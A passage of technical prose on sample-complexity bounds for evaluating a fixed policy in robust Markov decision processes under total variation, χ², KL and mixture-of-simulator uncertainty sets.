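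Their lower bound for learning also applies to evaluation. With too little data, every learner falls short by more than ε with probability at least 1/8 in one of two models. The candidate policies are the best policies for each model. Suppose we could estimate the robust values of both candidates to within ε/2, failing for each with probability below 1/16. Choosing the one with the higher estimate would then give a shortfall of at most ε with probability above 7/8, which the bound rules out when there is too little data. So evaluating at least one of these policies needs as much data as the learning bound requires, up to constants. For total variation, this determines the rate for a fixed policy up to logarithmic factors.

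The same argument transfers Shi and colleagues' lower bound for χ² sets. For the upper bound, we can use the dual form, which subtracts √(ρ·variance) from an average. For one fixed value function, the estimated standard deviation has a sampling error of order span(V)/√n. The total error is therefore of order √((1+ρ)/n)/(1−γ)², up to logarithmic factors, which matches the rate for learning. For most radii, there is still a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

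For KL sets, the result of Li and colleagues (2025) applies after we delete the unused actions. In an s-rectangular set, the worst case can put the whole shared limit A·ρ on the one action the policy takes, so the reduced problem has radius A·ρ. Li and colleagues' rate holds for every radius, so a total of S/((1−γ)⁴·p·ε²) samples is enough. Deleting actions also works for Lu and colleagues' average-reward estimate if the remaining process satisfies their assumptions.

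Randomised policies need a different argument, because there is no single action to keep. Yang and colleagues' uniform bounds (2022) cover both randomised policies and policies chosen from the same data, but they include the extra factor of S. This factor is probably unnecessary for a fixed randomised policy, because its one robust value function doesn't depend on the data.

Less is known about evaluation from incomplete logs. Shi and Chi's theorem guarantees a good policy, but their method deliberately underestimates values. Deriving an evaluation rate from C_rob would require a separate proof that uses the evaluated policy's visits instead of the best policy's.

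Robust evaluation is also possible without estimating a model. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) considered uncertainty sets made of mixtures of a few simulators, such as one for each plausible level of customer demand. They proved that, apart from the error of approximating the value function, on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to evaluate a fixed policy even with infinitely many states. Sets built from total variation, χ² or KL don't have this form, so the result doesn't close the gaps for them.
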